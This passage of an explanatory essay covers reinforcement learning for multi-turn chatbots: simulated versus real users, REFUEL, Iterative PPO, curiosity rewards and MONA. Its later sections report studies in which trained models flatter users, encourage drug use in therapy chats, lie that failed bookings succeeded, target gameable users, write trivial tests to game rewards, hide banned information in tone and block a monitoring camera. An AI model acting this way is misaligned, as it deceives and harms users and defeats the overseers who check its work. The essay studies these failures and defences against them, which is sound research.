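| Live conversations | Slow, and exposes people to unfinished models | Chance, because each user shows the result of only one reply |
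| Logged conversations | Low if the records already exist | The histories come from an older model |
| Simulated users | Computing time | The simulated user reacts differently from a person |

Estimates from live conversations are right on average, but they are precise only when there are many conversations. Suppose one version of a sales assistant makes a sale in 10% of conversations and another in 11%. A developer needs about 15,000 conversations with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, according to the standard sample-size formula.

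Logged and simulated conversations are much cheaper. Liang and colleagues used simulation to show raters the outcome of a decision. Estimating a reply's effect on later turns requires simulating every user message, so errors can build up from turn to turn.

### Why logged histories mislead

A common way to train on logged conversations is to treat everything before the last reply as a fixed prompt and train the model only on the last reply. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Regressing the Relative Future* that this causes covariate shift, a mismatch between the inputs a model sees in training and in use. The earlier replies in the training conversations came from an older model, whereas in use the model continues conversations that contain its own replies.

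Suppose the logs come from a tutor that asks a guiding question on 10% of turns, and training raises this to 90%. After five turns, the new tutor has asked a question every time in 59% of conversations, but the original tutor did so in only one in 100,000. The logs therefore contain almost no information about how students react to a sixth question in a row. A low training error doesn't show that the estimates are accurate for these conversations, because hardly any of them are in the training data.

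The developer could weight each logged conversation by how much more likely the new tutor is to produce it. A conversation with five questions would then count 59,049 times, and the estimate would depend on a few students.

The return logged after a reply also depends on the old model's later replies. If that model never followed a good plan through, the plan's first step will look less valuable in the logs than it would be for a model that did.

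### REFUEL

Gao and colleagues' method, REFUEL, trains the model on histories that it produces itself. Each round works as follows:

1. The current model talks to a simulated user for up to five turns.
2. The training code picks one of these turns at random, returns to it and samples a second reply from the model.
3. The model and the simulated user continue from the second reply to the end.
4. A reward model scores both complete conversations.
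5. The developer trains the model on the difference between the scores.

The two conversations are identical before the chosen turn, so the difference between their scores is, on average, the difference between the Q-values of the two replies.

The training rule comes from the best policy for raising the average Q-value without moving too far from the current policy π:

π_new(y | s) = π(y | s) exp(ηQ(s, y)) / Z(s)

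Here y is a reply, η sets the size of the update, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and subtracting the equation for a second reply y′ removes Z(s):

(1/η) [ln(π_new(y | s)/π(y | s)) − ln(π_new(y′ | s)/π(y′ | s))] = Q(s, y) − Q(s, y′)

The Q-values on the right are unknown, so REFUEL replaces them with the difference in scores and minimises the squared error. A single pair gives a noisy measurement, but least squares fits the average, which is the correct difference. The method uses the language model's own probabilities to estimate this difference, so it needs no critic.

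For example, suppose a tutor has five turns left, is equally likely to give the answer or ask a question on this turn, and will make the best choice on every later turn. With no discount, the Q-values are 5.5 for giving the answer and 6.25 for asking a question. At η = 1, the log-ratios should differ by 0.75, which makes the odds of asking about 2.1 to 1 and raises the probability of asking from 0.5 to 0.68.

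Gao and colleagues prove that REFUEL can match any policy that its training conversations cover well, apart from an error that depends on the regression's accuracy. That error also grows with the square root of a coverage ratio, the largest factor by which the better policy reaches some history more often than the current model does. If the better tutor asks questions on 90% of turns and the current one on 10%, the ratio after five turns is 59,049, and the error term is 243 times larger than with perfect coverage. Generating its own histories therefore doesn't help a model learn about plans it almost never tries.

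The main experiment trained Llama 3 8B, with Llama 3.1 70B simulating the user. GPT-4 compared the trained model's conversations with the original 8B model's on 500 test prompts. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose the trained model's conversation. The first three rows show results for REBEL, the single-turn method on which REFUEL is based.

| Training | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Average over five turns |
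|---|---|---|---|
| Logged histories, last reply only | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Logged histories, replies on any turn | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| Own histories, last reply only | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Own histories, replies on any turn (REFUEL, second round) | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no further training | 70.4% | 55.4% | 61.2% |

Training only the last reply on logged histories gave good first replies, but by turn 5 the model was no better than the original, as expected under covariate shift. Using the model's own histories raised the turn 5 result by more than 9 points, well beyond the sampling error of about 2 points in each figure. The evidence for training replies on every turn is weaker. With the model's own histories, doing so added 2.4 points on average and less than 1 point on turn 5.

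Gao and colleagues also tested REFUEL with user questions from existing conversations, so the user's next question was the same whatever the model wrote. REFUEL won 79.6% of comparisons with the original model on one dataset and 82.8% on another, while the best alternatives won 73.4% and 80.2%. The model's own conversation histories therefore matter even when it can't influence the user. This test cannot show whether the model learned to ask useful questions, since the user never answers them.

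### Rewriting logged conversations

A developer can also rewrite parts of the logged conversations. *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) started with 1,017 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate up to $2 to a children's charity. A language model read each finished conversation and proposed better messages at various points. Finding a better message is easier after the conversation has ended, because the other person's objections are already known. A second model then wrote the rest of the conversation from the new message, and a third estimated the donation.

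The new conversations made the dataset five times its original size. Hong, Lin and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the full dataset with offline reinforcement learning, which uses fixed data and makes cautious estimates for replies the data don't cover.

The weak point is the model that writes the rest of the conversation. Ordinary chatbots played the other person as too agreeable, so the researchers fine-tuned a chatbot on the original human conversations. They also trained a "hard" version on the quarter of conversations with the lowest donations.

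With simulated users, the trained model raised an average of $0.85, compared with $0.64 for a model trained on conversations that GPT-3.5 invented from scratch. With 15 real people, the averages were $0.57 and $0.52, but donations varied so much that this smaller difference could easily be due to chance. Half of the simulated users were unfriendly or sceptical, and Hong, Lin and colleagues suggest that their method helps most with such users.

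### How closely simulated users resemble people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 airline and shopping tasks to the same customer-service agent. The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with some.

The simulated customers were easier to serve than people. They tended to give all the details at once and rarely pushed back when something went wrong. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages and brief in 1%, while people were polite in 15% and brief in 29%. On a 0-to-100 index of overall similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0 and separate groups of people scored 92.7. A prompt written to correct the differences reduced one simulator's score from 70.9 to 64.6. The human participants were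 playing assigned roles, so they may not have behaved quite like real customers either.

If simulated users are more cooperative than real ones, a model trained on them can learn to choose the wrong reply. For example, if a guiding question works on half of simulated students but only one in ten real ones, a tutor trained in simulation with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 per turn will ask questions when it should give answers.

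In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how the choice of simulated user affects training. They trained several copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant, changing only the simulated user. Some simulators were chatbots instructed to play a user. Another was a model fine-tuned on the human messages in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations.

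Next, 283 people worked on writing tasks with pairs of assistants. The assistant trained with a basic role-playing chatbot won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, so the training made no noticeable difference. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1%. Larger role-playing models didn't produce significantly better assistants, but a larger fine-tuned simulator did.

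Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant one reply at a time on logged WildChat histories. On a benchmark of real tasks, it won 57% to 63% of comparisons against the assistants trained with role-playing chatbots, beating every one, so training with a poor simulator can be worse than ignoring later turns. It tied with the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. The benchmark favours logged training because both involve a single reply to a fixed history. In full simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher out of 100 than the one trained on logs.

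Fine-tuning on human messages doesn't always help. Zhou and colleagues tested four specialised simulators, and all scored well below the best general-purpose models. These simulators were small and had trouble following the detailed instructions of a customer-service task. Suh and colleagues' simulator, by contrast, only had to continue an ordinary chat. A developer should therefore test a simulator on the kind of conversation it will be used for.

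Other work from 2026 found further problems:

- Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points with the model playing the user. Simulated users were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.
- *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a large gap between 24 simulators and real users on coding and writing tasks. Combining two simulators with different strengths was a first step towards narrowing it.
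- *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes a simulated customer who gave a phone number before the agent had asked for it, which removed the step that the task was supposed to test. The most common failure by simulated users hardly showed up in the agent's reward.

Even a good simulator can become inaccurate during training, because the assistant changes and produces histories unlike those the simulator learned from. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from real partial conversations and simulating only a few turns, so that errors build up less. But the benefit of a clarifying question may not appear within those few turns.

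### Iterative PPO

Jiang, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative PPO*, avoid simulated users by alternating between deployment and training. Their example is an assistant at Meta that suggests messages for a business to send to its customers. The reward is 1 if the customer does what the business wants, such as buying something, and 0 otherwise. Each round has three steps:

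1. Deploy the current model and record its conversations.
2. Label each reply with its discounted return, and train a network to predict this return from the transcript and the reply. The network is an estimate of Q for the current model.
3. Run ordinary single-turn RLHF with this network as the reward model.

The third step looks at only one reply at a time, but its score already includes a forecast of later turns.

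To see why a round improves the model, let V and A be the value and advantage functions of the old model. In a conversation conducted by the new model, the expected sum of discounted advantages is

E[ Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)) ]

Each turn adds γᵗ⁺¹V(sₜ₊₁), and the next turn subtracts the same amount. Only the rewards and the first −V(s₀) remain, so

V_new(s₀) − V(s₀) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ A(sₜ, aₜ) ]

If the new model's replies have an average Q at least as high as the old model's in every state, their average advantage is never negative. The right-hand side is then at least zero, so the new model is at least as good as the old one from any starting point.

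In the tutoring example, suppose the old tutor almost always gives answers. At γ = 0.9, the answer has a Q-value of about 10 and the question about 13.5. Single-turn training on these values teaches the tutor to ask, which raises its value to 16.4.

The proof assumes that Q is accurate for every state and reply. If the estimates can be wrong by ε, an apparent improvement in a state is certain to be real only if it is larger than 2ε. In the worst case, the new model's value falls by 2ε/(1−γ). With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, this is a fall of 1, so the bound guarantees nothing when a conversation's total reward is at most 1.

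The logs must also contain the kinds of reply being evaluated. If the old tutor never asks questions, the network must extrapolate to estimate their value. Repeated training on the same logs makes this worse, because the model moves towards replies that the data don't cover. Jiang and colleagues therefore collect new conversations after each round. This limits covariate shift, but each round of training has to wait until the latest model has been deployed and new conversations collected.

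The first version of the paper, from November 2025, contained only theory. A later version, which calls the method IterPO and uses GRPO instead of PPO, adds experiments on six kinds of negotiation. The same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model played both sides, but only one side was trained. Training ran for four rounds, with 400 conversations in each. The table shows the average discounted return on new scenarios.

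| Negotiation | Before training | Single-turn training, γ = 0 | IterPO, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling used goods | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Agreeing a job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Agreeing a joint project | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Counting later turns helped most when the two sides could trade several items or issues. IterPO learned to trade things it valued less for things it valued more, and to reveal its own priorities less often. Counting later turns made almost no difference when the only issue was the price of used goods. In negotiations over camping supplies, a method that learns from whether each conversation ended in agreement scored 0.54, better than either approach.

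Discounting favours quick agreements, but the final deals also improved without the discount in all six tasks. The results are decent evidence that the algorithm works, but not that it can forecast what people will do, since another language model stood in for the customer. Jiang and colleagues also note that the method needs a starting model that succeeds often enough to learn from, and that long or very unpredictable conversations would make Q harder to estimate.

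### A reward for learning about the user

A question that reveals what a user wants may not pay off until much later. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, give the model an extra reward as soon as it learns something. They assume that each user has a fixed hidden type, such as a preferred way of learning. After every turn, a separate classifier reads the conversation and gives a probability for each type. Let φ be the probability of the true type minus what a random guess would give. The theoretical form of the extra reward is

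γφₜ₊₁ − φₜ

Suppose there are two learning styles, and a question on the first turn raises the probability of the correct one from 0.5 to 0.9, where it stays. Then φ rises from 0 to 0.4. At γ = 0.9, the reward is 0.36 on the first turn and −0.04 on every later turn. The discount factors for the later turns sum to 9, so the discounted total is 0.36 − 0.04 × 9 = 0.

In an endless conversation, the extra reward always totals −φ₀, whatever the model does, because the other terms cancel. It therefore cannot change which policy is best. It only makes a good policy easier to find, by adding reward immediately after a useful question and subtracting it later.

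Wan and colleagues left out γ in their experiments and used φₜ₊₁ − φₜ. In the example, this gives a reward of 0.4 on the first turn and nothing afterwards. If the model's question comes on the third turn instead, the discounted total is 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.32, and if there is no question, the total is 0. This version can therefore change the best policy, because it rewards learning about the user even when the information is useless. Setting γ to 1 wouldn't fix this in a conversation that ends, because the total would then depend on the final value of φ. The developer would also have to set φ to zero in the absorbing state.

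The reward was tested in the simulated classroom of Shani and colleagues, with students who preferred either stories or hands-on activities. Gemini 1.5 Pro compared each teacher with one trained without the extra reward.

| Extra reward on each turn | Wins on personalisation | Wins on conversation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the probability of the true style | 75% | 40% |
| Increase in the logarithm of that probability | 74% | 58% |
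| The probability itself, minus a random guess | 63% | 41% |

All three made the teacher adapt better to the student, but only the logarithmic version also improved the conversation. The reward in the last row gives 0.4 on every turn once the teacher knows the style, and the teacher trained with it learned to prolong its lessons.

Wan and colleagues also tried rewarding the classifier's certainty, whether or not it was right. One teacher trained this way kept insisting on hands-on activities after the student had asked for stories, apparently because this made the classifier more certain. Rewarding accuracy avoids the problem but requires knowing the user's true type. A simulation can supply the type, but a developer with real users would have to ask them or wait for evidence.

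### Signs that a forecast is wrong

Some errors are visible before a model reaches users, and others only afterwards.

- The model does well only with the simulated user it trained on. Suh and colleagues' assistant scored 88.5 out of 100 with its role-playing partner and 72.9 with the fine-tuned simulator. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7 and 82.5.
- Performance falls as the conversation goes on. With the fine-tuned simulator, the gap between the two kinds of assistant widened on later turns, but with a role-playing user it stayed about the same.
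- Simulated users don't leave. Role-playing chatbots almost never ended a conversation in Suh and colleagues' tests. Unless the developer accounts for departures in γ, the forecast will give too much weight to turns that real users never reach.
- The model stops asking for information it needs, because simulated users volunteer it.
- Real returns are lower than the Q-network predicted. If a round of Iterative PPO has worked, the new model's average return should be at least as high as the old model's Q-values for the new replies. A clear shortfall means that the network overestimated those replies or that the users have changed.
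- Two models change places when people replace the simulated users. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports that four sets of simulator tests all failed to detect a simulated user that favoured one agent, although this changed the agents' ranking. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people repeat a small share of the tasks, both easy and hard, to check that the ranking holds.

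## Checking whether the model gains by changing the user

A model whose return includes later turns can raise that return by helping the user, or by turning the user into someone who gives higher ratings. A longer horizon increases the gain from both. A developer can't tell from the return alone which has happened, because it contains only the ratings.

### Flattery in the tutoring example

Suppose the tutor has a third option with an unskilled student, which is to announce that the student has already mastered the subject. This flattery earns 0.5 now, and the student reports a reward of 3 on every later turn. The student learns nothing, and by the standard they held at the start, those later turns would score 0. The reported value of flattery is

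0.5 + 3γ/(1−γ)

Always giving the answer is worth 1/(1−γ), and flattery is worth (0.5 + 2.5γ)/(1−γ). Flattery is therefore better when 0.5 + 2.5γ > 1, which happens when the per-turn discount factor γ is above 0.2.

| γ per turn | Always give the answer | Always ask | Flatter, as reported | Flatter, by the original standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.33 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
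| 0.9 | 10 | 16.4 | 27.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 196 | 297.5 | 0.5 |

Asking a guiding question is no longer the best choice at any γ. The best choice is now to give the answer when γ is below 0.2 and to flatter the student when γ is above 0.2. Raising γ to 0.9, which made the original tutor teach well, now makes the tutor flatter the student. Flattery is also Blackwell optimal, since it is best for every γ close enough to 1.

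This depends on flattered students reporting more than skilled ones. If flattered students reported 1.5 per turn instead of 3, the tutor should give answers up to γ = 0.5, flatter between 0.5 and about 0.78, and ask questions above that, so lengthening the horizon would first introduce flattery and later eliminate it.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a general version for processes in which an action can permanently switch a person from one standard to another. If the long-run average reward after the switch is higher than the best average without it, a long enough horizon makes the switch optimal. Their theorem covers only deterministic processes, but the same comparison works here. Flattery averages 3 per turn and teaching averages 2, so flattery earns more in the long run. If flattery averaged 1.5, teaching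 would earn more.

They also reconcile conflicting earlier views on whether long or short horizons are safer. A longer horizon lets a model discover kinds of influence that take many turns, and it gives later gains more time to outweigh the reward given up to influence the user. But it can also reveal that some influence backfires. They give the example of clickbait, which gets a click today but loses the user's trust later, so only a recommender with a short horizon favours it. No choice of horizon removes all three effects.

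### Whose standard should count

An ordinary MDP has one reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the model's actions can change θ. The same turn can be worth 0 to a student at the start of the course and 3 to the same student after being flattered. Adding θ to the state lets the model predict these changes, but the developer still has to decide which score to use.

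The obvious objective, the sum of the scores the user gives each turn at the time, rewards flattery. In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but once he believes the theories he scores each further exposure at +100. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the system gets the highest total by converting him. With discounting, if leaving him alone scores 0, converting him gives the higher total when γ is above 0.5.

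Judging everything by the user's *final* preferences gives the model even more reason to change them, because the user's earlier objections no longer count. Converting Bob is optimal even with a horizon of one step. Using final preferences is still defensible, since people often understand an experience better afterwards. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance between this approach and standard RLHF, in which raters judge a reply after reading it, so a reply that persuades the rater is rewarded.

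Using the user's *initial* preferences gives the right result in the tutoring example: flattery is worth 0.5, and at γ = 0.9 the tutor should ask questions. But the user can then never legitimately change their mind. If Bob already believes the theories when the developer records his preferences, the best policy keeps him believing them and pulls him back if he starts to doubt. Optimizing for initial preferences can also mean influencing someone in ways that make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into a life that he then hates, and keeps pushing because his original self would have approved.

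That leaves *reflective* preferences, meaning what the user would want after learning the facts and thinking them over. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" is a well-known proposal of this kind. A student who understood what had happened would presumably reject the flattery, and might also drop an early goal that had turned out to be a mistake. But nobody can observe these preferences, so someone has to decide which facts and how much reflection to assume, and those decisions can build the developer's own values into the answer. Even when the standard is correct, the action that scores best by it can be one that moves people away from it, as with the poet's ambition.

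A more cautious rule allows only policies that every version of the user would prefer to having no system. This permits influence that every version welcomes, but in Bob's case the only policy it allows is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and conclude that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

I would still use the initial standard for a tutor. A student who signs up to learn algebra has stated a goal, the developer can test whether the student has reached it, and the course is short. The standard becomes less suitable as the relationship gets longer, so a companion chatbot that has talked with someone for five years needs some way to let the old goals lapse.

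### Training on users' feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on users' ratings produces this kind of influence. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs up or thumbs down. After each round, they trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then collected new ones.

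There were four settings. In one, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use. In another, an assistant tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. The third covered political questions, and the fourth covered advice on trying something harmful for the first time. Harmful behaviour emerged in all four, often within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged users' drug use, and the booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded.

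In the therapy setting, the researchers then made most users sensible and a few "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions, and it encouraged their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The usual precautions worked poorly. In the therapy setting, harm barely fell even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training mix. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but the booking assistant switched from lying to talking users out of the trip. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and when 2% of users were gameable, the therapy model scored the same as the original model.

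These conversations lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training was unstable and they saw no significant increase in harm. Their results are therefore strong evidence that models learn to exploit gameable ratings during training, but we can learn very little about γ from them.

Later work supports the assumption that people approve of replies that are bad for them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, even when users mentioned manipulation or deception. The 1,604 participants in its two experiments rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

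The share of users at risk may be small. In 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. That is well below 2%, but Williams and colleagues saw little sign of the targeting fading as the share of gameable users fell. The comparison is rough, because being vulnerable is not the same as being gameable. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 prompts written to invite replies that take over the user's judgment, choosing the replies it scored highest barely changed the rate of such replies. A reward model of this kind would therefore do little to increase or reduce the pressure towards harmful influence.

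Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated the experiment with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, making half of the users gameable and training with GRPO. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than the rest. This gap tended to shrink with model size in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84) and grow with it in the advice and political settings (+0.81 and +0.72).

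Follow-up tests suggest that larger models were more cautious in the therapy setting because the prompt described the model as a therapist and the user as vulnerable. In the advice setting, the only clue was how eagerly the user sought validation, which larger models were better at detecting and exploiting. Real users rarely arrive with a description of their weaknesses, so the advice setting is probably closer to an ordinary chatbot. However, all the models tested were much smaller than leading systems, and the trend might change again at larger sizes.

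### Optimising one step at a time

If the incentive to change the user comes from later rewards, the developer can stop training on later rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose doing this without making the model short-sighted. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training sets γ to 0 per step, and an overseer adds a score for how useful the action looks for the future. The model then picks the action a that maximises

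r_now(s, a) + r_approval(s, a)

In the tutoring example, suppose the overseer uses the student's original standard and γ = 0.9 to forecast the value of later turns. The forecast is 16.4 after a question, 14.7 after an answer and 0 after flattery. Adding the immediate rewards gives 16.4, 15.7 and 0.5, so the tutor asks a question. The calculation doesn't include the flattered student's future reports of 3. The overseer would have to overrate flattery by almost 16 before the tutor preferred it.

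This resembles the argument that ordinary RLHF is already far-sighted if raters judge regret. In MONA, however, the forecast is a deliberate part of the design, and the overseer may not base it on what actually happened. Iterative PPO, from the previous section, also trains on one reply at a time, but its scores come from recorded outcomes. If its Q-network were trained on these students' reports, it would assign flattery a value of 27.5.

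Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods.

- **Writing code.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it wrote correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on hidden tests. The MONA model had a lower measured reward and wrote better code.
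- **Loan decisions.** The model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly. With ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in its tone, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model did not.
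- **Camera Dropbox.** In a small grid world, an agent should push one box into a hole. It can get a second reward by blocking the camera that watches the hole.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from the original team's released data for agents trained with PPO. The ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of runs, while the MONA agent never blocked it and behaved as intended in 99.9% of runs.

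These are the most direct experiments on the horizon, since the reward stayed the same and only the number of earlier steps credited with it changed. With language models, two steps were enough to cause the problem. But the models tampered with tests, a summary and a camera, and nobody has run the same comparison on a model that can change a person's preferences.

How well MONA works depends heavily on the overseer. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgment in the loan task with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the job, the hidden signals came back. Approval based on outcomes gradually turns MONA into ordinary reinforcement learning, so Farquhar and colleagues argue against using hindsight feedback, such as RLHS, for very capable future models. But hindsight corrects an overseer whom a single reply has misled, which MONA can't do, so developers face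 a difficult choice between the two. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not solve sycophancy within one reply, so if the tutor's flattery convinces the overseer too, MONA will reinforce it.

### What short horizons cost

MONA can teach only plans whose value the overseer can see in advance. An overseer who believes that guiding questions work one time in ten slightly prefers answers (see the section on comparisons), so a MONA tutor would learn to give answers. A tutor trained in the ordinary way with a long horizon would learn that the questions work half the time. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the 37th move in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first thought the move was a mistake, so they would not have approved it.

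In the loan task, the MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality. The ordinary model scored higher, but the extra reward was reward the developer didn't want. Poor approval can hurt performance more. In Camera Dropbox, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all when forecasts were noisier, although even with a lot of noise some horizon gave good results without tampering. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a trained one, and the best agent never tampered but completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Most of that shortfall probably comes from too little training, since Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time because they thought developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking.

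Dropping the approval while keeping γ = 0 is worse. Suppose flattery gave a reward of 1.5 immediately but only 0.5 on later turns, because the student stops trusting the tutor. A tutor with γ = 0 would flatter, and one with γ = 0.9 would ask questions. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of current training has this fault. It cites a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI raised productivity at first while the doctors' expertise gradually eroded. A rating at the end of each task would have recorded only the productivity gain. The paper describes training methods as one cause among several. Most of the harms it lists were found in studies of AI use that did not vary the training.

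The position paper *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026), which proposed the optional well-being mode mentioned earlier, gives the example of a conversation in which the user becomes more and more agitated. A model trained on immediate approval keeps the conversation going and emotionally rewarding, even though ending it might be better.

According to Denton and colleagues, recommender platforms noticed that clicks were a poor guide to what users wanted and began optimising for long-term value. Most measured that value by whether users kept coming back, and optimising for this can make compulsive use worse. The platforms lengthened the horizon but still used a reward that the system could raise by changing the user. A chatbot developer who raises γ while rewarding retention would make the same mistake.

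A better reward may still be paternalistic. A student who wants the answer at 11 p.m. may have good reasons, and a tutor that insists on asking questions instead overrides them for the sake of a future the student hasn't chosen. Denton and colleagues ask developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what horizon and by which values, but don't propose a single definition of welfare.

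### Tests to run

A developer can compare behaviour across γ by training at least two models from the same starting point with the same source of reward, one with γ = 0 per turn and one with a long horizon. The next step is to count behaviours such as praise, guiding questions and attempts to stop the user leaving. Any behaviour that becomes common only at high γ deserves a closer look, though it may be harmless, since both teaching and flattery in the tutoring example need a γ above some threshold. If the models behave alike, the developer should check that the long-horizon model achieved a higher return in training. If it didn't, the optimiser may have failed, as it seems to have done in Williams and colleagues' ten-step runs.

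**Judges can score the transcripts by the user's initial standard.** Before the first turn, users say what they want and how they would recognise success. The judges score every turn against that statement without seeing the later ratings. At γ = 0.9, the flatterer's return is 27.5 by the student's reports and 0.5 by the initial standard, while the questioning tutor's is 16.4 by both. If the gap between the two returns widens during training, that is a warning but not proof of harm, because a student who only wanted to pass the exam may come to love the subject. Somebody has to read the conversations to tell whether the change was harmful.

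Preferences can also shift without affecting the scores. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes measuring how far users' expected preferences differ between two policies, and limiting both the total difference and the change at each step. Since preferences are hard to observe, it suggests comparing people's choices in a fixed situation. For example, the developer could randomly assign students to the new tutor or the old one, then let each student choose between a practice problem and its solution. If 60% of the old tutor's students choose to practise and only 35% of the new tutor's do, the new tutor has probably changed what its students want. About 60 students per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. A third group with no tutor would show how preferences change on their own.

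**The overall rate can hide harm to susceptible users.** If a model behaves harmfully in 80% of conversations with the most susceptible 2% of users and 1% of conversations with everyone else, the overall rate is 2.6%, which looks like a minor problem. A random sample of 500 conversations would include only about ten with susceptible users, so the developer should sample that group more heavily and report its results separately. It also helps to test the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in a sign of susceptibility, such as how much the user wants reassurance.

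The result of the check also depends on when it is run and which prompts it uses. Eshuijs and colleagues found that three of their models treated the two kinds of user alike before training but diverged widely by the end, so a check on the starting model would have missed the problem. General benchmarks also mostly failed to predict it. The exception was a sycophancy test, which predicted the gap well in the advice setting (a rank correlation of −0.87, with higher scores meaning safer models) but not in the therapy setting. The prompts should therefore come from the situations in which the model was trained and will be used.

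Simulated users are convenient for all three tests, but they may hide the effect. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared real and simulated conversations and found that real people and models reinforced each other's sycophancy. Simulated users were more sycophantic than the models, and when a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became less so on its next turn. A model could therefore draw real users into escalating agreement and still look fine in simulation.

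At least the final check should therefore involve people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) provides a template, using experiments on public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques separately from how much participants' beliefs and decisions change. A developer needs both measurements, because a tutor can change what students want without using any technique that a judge would recognise as manipulative.
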